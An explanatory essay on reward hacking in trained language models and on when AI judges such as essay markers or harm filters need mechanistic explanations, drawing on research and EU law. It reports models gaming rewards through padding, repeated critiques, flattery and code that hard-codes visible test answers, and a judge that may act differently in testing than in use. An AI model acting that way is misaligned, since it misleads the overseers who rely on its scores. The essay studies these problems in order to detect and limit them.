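The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The same formula fitted the results well. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

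### Padding, repetition and flattery

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys how models exploit the scores they are trained on. It reports that they do this most often through writing style, especially length. Models learn to repeat statements, use complicated formatting and add empty phrases. The survey argues that length is particularly easy to exploit because a single score can represent it more easily than a subtler quality such as concision. People's ratings may also encourage longer answers, since raters in the PRISM dataset gave them higher scores.

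*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge answers by rewarding it for writing critiques that resembled people's. The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human points that the model's critiques covered. The model learned to write an excessive number of critiques, which made some bound to match, and its results on independent tests got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the program comparing the critiques to check for repetition first.

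They caught both tricks because they had a second measure of success and because anyone who read the output could see the repetition. A subtler habit, such as sounding slightly overconfident, might have gone unnoticed.

Several recent methods try to prevent reward models from responding to length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one that weakened the correlation between length and score. On a hard set of test pairs, built so that superficial cues conflict with quality, its two versions were right 60.4% and 59.2% of the time, gains of 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points. These pairs resemble the 100 that separate judges A and B. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the improved reward models still have much in common with B.

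*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score for preferred answers to maths problems barely changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of different lengths. A developer would want this if length is irrelevant. But if the longer answers were better because they showed more of the working, it would be a mistake to score them about the same as the shorter ones.

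Another remedy is to average several reward models, but if the people who supplied the preferences liked long answers, every model will probably score those answers higher.

The remedy in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a component called the Hacker to search for weaknesses and generate examples of exploitation. The researchers tested it on length, flattery and computer code. The flattery test checks whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the code test, a model can write a program that solves the problem, or cheat by writing in the answers that the visible tests expect. GPT-4 classified which programs cheated, and hidden tests measured how often the programs worked. There is no hidden test for whether an essay is moving, so a developer who used this method on essays would need people to decide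 which of the Hacker's discoveries were exploits.

A judge's reliability on naturally occurring cases is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on cases that someone has selected or written to score well with it. No More Marking's trials measure how well its judges agree with teachers on essays that pupils wrote without trying to score well with those judges. We can't predict from them what will happen once pupils practise with the same model at home and keep whatever raises their marks.

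Even judge A is vulnerable to this. Pupils can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but one who can keep submitting a weak essay only needs to get lucky once. With a 10% chance of a mistake each time, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one undeserved win. Limiting each pupil to one submission would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with judge B, which would reward a padded essay the first time.

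### The cases nobody writes up

Researchers are more likely to publish a paper about a pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals than about one that recognised pneumonia, so we can't infer from the X-ray cases that most accurate models rely on shortcuts. If journals carried 20 such failures, they could have come from 25 models or 25,000. The retinal networks became well known because their success was surprising, and people are less curious about how a model works when it reliably does something unsurprising.

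Some failures also go unreported because nobody notices them. A model that relied on chest tubes might do well in every published test, and the patients it missed might never appear in a study. We therefore can't infer from case reports how common shortcuts are, or even whether the reports make the problem look bigger or smaller than it is.

To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose models without knowing how they had turned out, then test them all in the same way. Zech and colleagues did something like this on a small scale. In five comparisons, they tested a network on X-rays from the institutions that supplied its training data and on X-rays from elsewhere. The network did significantly worse elsewhere in three of them. The other two both used the Indiana X-rays, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, possibly too few to reveal a difference.

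## When a mechanistic explanation should be required

Zech and colleagues could tell that their pneumonia network did worse on X-rays from other hospitals only because they had some to test it on. If they had understood how the network worked internally, they might have seen without those X-rays that it relied on where an image came from. This is one reason to require a mechanistic explanation before people act on a model's verdicts. Another is that someone who wants to appeal a verdict needs to know what to dispute. An explanation can also help establish whether a harmful mistake is the responsibility of the developer, because the design was faulty, or of whoever supplied bad input.

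*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Rudin compares COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with three rules an algorithm found in data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

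A defendant can see that the first rule counts being male against him, and can argue that it shouldn't. A judge can see that the rules ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Simple rules also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

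Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a model this simple need not be less accurate, at least when the data are meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results to find and correct problems in the data.

An essay isn't a short list of meaningful quantities, though, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that interpretable models are hard to build for text and images. Even in Zhang and colleagues' interpretable reward model, only the last step was readable.

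Rudin also proposes, more modestly, that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions until they have shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. A school can't try every possible model, but it could at least compare its AI marker with a formula based on length, spelling and vocabulary. If the marker is hardly any better, the school has little reason to prefer it and little evidence that it responds to anything beyond those features.

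### Accuracy and unexplained treatments

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies moods. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses these examples to argue that patients care more about whether something works than about how. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings benefits that make up for the lost accuracy.

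A mechanistic explanation can't be a general condition of responsible use, since few people would give up aspirin until chemists had explained how it works. But the comparison with aspirin works best where the cases a model judges stay the same, as headaches do. Doctors also used penicillin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and its early success against many infections didn't last because bacteria adapted. Pupils who learn what an automated marker rewards, and people who try to get past a harm filter, adapt in a similar way.

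Hatherley and colleagues make a different reply, that patients benefit from an accurate verdict only if doctors act on it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when it has a good record, and they do so more when it seems opaque. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 85% of the time, and follows a model in a fraction f of cases, whether or not it happens to be right in them. If the model is right with probability m, then

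$$\text{overall success rate} = f\,m + (1-f) \times 0.85$$

In a hypothetical example, doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 40% of cases, so 89% of their final decisions are right. An interpretable model is right 92% of the time, and doctors follow it in 80% of cases, so 90.6% of their final decisions are right. The less accurate model would help more patients.

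Only a trial in real clinics could show whether doctors behave like this, and their distrust might fade as they got used to the opaque model. The argument also holds only if a doctor can ignore the model's verdict. A filter that blocks posts automatically works the same whether or not its owner trusts it.

### Explanations that mislead

LIME, a widely used method for explaining an opaque model with a simpler one, takes a single verdict and fits a linear formula that gives the same verdict in that case. Babic and colleagues object that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. Suppose that an essay marker gives a score out of 20 that depends on the number of words, L:

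$$\text{score} = 20 - \left(\frac{L-600}{100}\right)^2$$

A 400-word essay scores 16 out of 20, and at that length the score rises by 4 marks per 100 words. From a linear explanation, the pupil would conclude that they should write more. If they then write 800 words, the explanation predicts a score of 32, but the marker gives 16 again. The explanation is accurate for small changes in length, but it doesn't help a pupil who doubles the length of the essay.

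A second model can also match an opaque model's verdicts while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history, which COMPAS does use, are correlated with race. The approximation might therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS doesn't.

Researchers who intervene on a model's own activations, instead of imitating its verdicts, can avoid this mistake. But Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that such researchers still have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with. They suggest checking that one method gives consistent explanations for related cases, and that different methods agree with each other, but admit that every method could still give the same wrong explanation. A rule that requires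 explanations therefore has to specify how to test them. Otherwise a developer can comply by supplying any plausible account.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues more broadly that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Treating it as the goal makes them overlook other ways of getting those things. For example, a school worried that its marker penalises dialect can have some essays rewritten in standard English and compare the marks. If a law made schools answerable for every mark they issue, a pupil with a complaint wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside the marker.

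This works well when someone already suspects a problem. An explanation is most valuable when it exposes a shortcut that nobody suspected, and Krishnan's alternatives are weakest in those cases.

### The charge of a double standard

Appeal courts review trial judges' decisions without examining their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who demand to see a model's inner workings hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Human decision-makers give reasons, but they often invent them afterwards. A loan officer, for example, may decide largely on how well dressed the applicant is.

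Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. To explain why Mary stays in on Saturday night, it is enough to say that she is saving for a house. They support some right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but think that everyday explanations like this one should usually be enough. Insisting on more could keep accurate systems out of medicine and law, where they might do the most good. An article in The Psychologist describes a similar argument from a research team, and adds that someone first has to show that the algorithm is more accurate than people.

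*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard of requiring more explanation for algorithms' decisions than for people's. Their example is the Lion Air Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the control software to push the nose down. To prevent another crash, an engineer needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Being told that the software "believed" the nose was too high wouldn't help. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than a brain, and so are more responsible for what it does.

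The point about responsibility seems right, but the crash supports requiring something less than a mechanistic explanation. The engineer needs a description of the system's parts and how they are connected, much like the "construction model" that Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to have. A similar description of a language model wouldn't show why it prefers one essay to another.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that everyday explanations are always available. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a combination of pixel values such as

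$$x_1^{7} \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^{3}} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

which matches no belief that anyone could name. An explanation in terms of beliefs would then be made up. This is a good objection to Zerilli and colleagues, but the formula isn't much of a substitute. Someone whose dog the network had missed would learn nothing from it.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people are opaque too, but that their opacity is less worrying than that of models. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so we know roughly which mistakes to expect from them, whereas models change quickly and differ from one another. The padding experiments support Hill, since GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers while newer models tended to mark them down. A headteacher with 20 years' experience has some idea of how a new teacher might go wrong, but what she knows about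 last year's model may mislead her about this year's. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence about a model. Testing each new version would supply much of that evidence, but could miss the strange and unforeseen errors that worry Hill most.

Experts may be a better comparison than people in general. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, observes that most patients couldn't follow a full account of their doctor's reasoning but can reasonably trust the doctor anyway. Other doctors, however, can follow the reasoning and object to it. Ross acknowledges that there may be nobody who can do this with a very complex model.

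### Asking a skilled judge for reasons

Demanding reasons can also do harm. Kulveit (2022) illustrates this in *Limits to Legibility* with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo searches through sequences of moves, which a person can read. The other is a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, that estimates how promising a position is, and nobody can easily trace an estimate back to those games. If someone demanded reasons, a programmer could make AlphaGo display a few sequences of moves that happened to agree with the network's estimate. A viewer might find them convincing and still have only a superficial understanding of where the estimate came from.

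Kulveit thinks people work similarly, and describes three dangers in pressing them for reasons. They may invent arguments to justify their intuitions. They may start choosing whatever is easiest to defend, just as a Go grandmaster who had to justify every move would play worse. And they may drop a sound intuition when someone refutes the weak argument they invented for it.

In Kulveit's example of the last danger, someone feels that a friend shouldn't teach a certain person a productivity system. When the friend asks why, they mention some research they saw discussed on Twitter, and when the friend says the studies are weak, they drop the objection. But the feeling came from knowing many similar people, and nobody has offered evidence against it. Kulveit would prefer them to admit that they can't explain the feeling, describe the experience behind it, and add that similar feelings have been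 right more than half the time.

This is a better answer, but being right "more than half" the time is weak evidence of reliability. If 70% of people abandon productivity systems, someone who always predicts failure will be right 70% of the time. Kulveit's argument also protects only intuitions that are in fact good, yet the morally dumbfounded students could have used it to defend a verdict that rested only on disgust.

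A school that requires an AI marker to justify every mark runs the first of Kulveit's risks, because a developer can train a model to write justifications that teachers like. It is less clear that giving reasons would make the marks worse. The jam study suggests it might, but most of the image judges described earlier did better when they reasoned first.

### What different people need

Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easy it is to grasp. If h is the model and g is the explanation, the best explanation is the one that minimises

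$$\text{discrepancy}(g, h) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(g)$$

where λ is how much the reader minds a long explanation. If λ is zero, the best explanation is the model itself, which is perfectly faithful and helps nobody. A developer hunting for a fault has a small λ, and a pupil has a large one.

A pupil who thinks her essay deserved a higher mark needs reasons she can dispute, such as "the second half contradicts the first", and somebody with the power to change the mark. She has little use for a mechanistic explanation, however detailed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asks whether the explanations researchers produce are useful to the people affected by decisions, and a list of active features probably wouldn't be useful to her.

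Babic and colleagues would accept such reasons even if they played no part in the model's verdict. They distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that justify the act, and think the second kind is enough. They point out that an appeal court looks for legal errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, but doesn't investigate what really motivated the judge.

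Courts do consider motives in one respect, though. They disqualify judges who stand to gain from a ruling, however well argued it is. An example from Babic and colleagues shows why. They imagine a fully transparent system for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system needn't make people trust it. But if the system had been opaque, the hospital could have given the driver a sound-looking justification, and nobody would have known that the car affected the decision. A pupil who suspects something similar in the marking of her essay needs a behavioural test as well as reasons. The school could change the feature she suspects and have the model mark the essay again.

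A test record is usually the best guide to when a teacher should rely on the marker, especially if it gives separate results for different kinds of essay. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, agree that testers can establish reliability and fairness without transparency, but think transparency can give users something more. They imagine a doctor who plans one treatment and finds that a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns about a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. An accuracy figure wouldn't help her discover that risk or, in another case, find that the model had made a mistaken connection and should be overruled.

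Lim and colleagues say that this benefit requires an explanation that closely matches how the model works, but teachers may need less than that. If a model writes that an essay contradicts itself in its last paragraph, the teacher can read the paragraph to check. The comment is useful if it is true of the essay, whether or not it affected the mark.

Developers have the best claim to a mechanistic explanation because they have to worry about untested cases. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers opacity in medical models a problem when it threatens their performance in new settings or makes it harder for doctors to use them well. Grote thinks building interpretable models is a more promising remedy than relying on a record of success.

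Even a supporter of interpretability research may not want to rely on it yet. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers how to judge a model's risks if one's livelihood depended on it, and chooses a huge amount of testing by people and AI systems trying to expose the model's weaknesses. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no mechanistic analysis had revealed the problem beforehand. Potts still wants serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioural tests will eventually fail as the stakes rise and more people try to defeat them. These tests can already mislead, because a judge that grows more lenient when told the consequences of a low score may give different verdicts in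 use than in testing.

### Photographs, essays and a harm filter

A model that picks the best of someone's holiday photographs doesn't need a mechanistic explanation. A bad choice does little harm, and the owner can see it and choose again. But if a developer uses the same model as a reward model to train an image generator, the generator will reproduce the model's quirks in many new pictures, and nobody will check each one. The developer would then have good reason to examine the model's internals.

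The evidence needed before a model marks essays depends largely on how the school uses the marks. A test record is enough for feedback on practice work that a teacher will also read. When a mark decides whether a student gets a degree, the university should also test how the model responds to cues that are likely to cause unfairness, publish the results for different groups of students, and have a person re-mark work on request. Requiring a complete mechanistic explanation as well would in effect ban language models from marking, since nobody can supply one, and return the work to human markers, who can't supply one either. A university whose model often puts work in the wrong degree class might still be right to go back to human markers, but the reason would be the model's errors.

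The case for a mechanistic explanation is strongest for a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons or poisons. Its owner would need millions of labelled cases to show that mistakes are rare enough, and attackers will look for cases unlike any of them. But a strict requirement could make the filter worse if it led the owner to use a list of banned words, which is completely explainable but which people can get past by spelling "poison" with a zero. A detailed public explanation of a better filter might also help attackers evade it.

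A more sensible requirement would be for the developer to search the filter's internal workings for unsuspected cues, alter any it finds to see whether the verdicts change, and show the results to independent inspectors. If one missed case could be catastrophic and neither the tests nor the explanation can rule it out, the owner shouldn't rely on the filter alone. A second safeguard that fails in different ways, such as limiting who can use the system, may reduce the danger more than a partial explanation would.

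### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over some fully automated decisions. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A non-binding recital also mentions an explanation of the decision. According to Zerilli and colleagues, early draft guidance from Europe's data protection authorities recommended also giving a complex mathematical explanation if experts needed it to check how the process worked.

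The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

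The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model reached its result. But a company could find out how different data would have changed the result by rerunning the model on altered data. That is a behavioural test, so the ruling doesn't require a mechanistic explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to people who suffer certain serious effects from a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those for evaluating what students have learned. This explanation also doesn't have to cover the internal computation. The Act requires more from developers, whose technical documentation for such a system must describe its general logic and main design choices, but this is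 closer to the engineer's description of an aircraft than to a mechanistic explanation.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until as late as December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, a university should check the current timetable before telling students what they can demand. The right to information under the data protection regulation doesn't depend on that timetable.

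The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes someone's post to give them a specific statement of reasons and to say whether it used automated tools. The platform doesn't have to explain how its filter works internally.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, defends this general approach for government decisions. It argues that an agency using AI should explain its decisions in ordinary language, to the same standard as before, and remain fully responsible for them. This gives people something to contest but offers little protection against a hidden cue. When only the loan applicant's religion changed, Claude Sonnet 4 still gave financial reasons, and an official could have copied either one into a letter.
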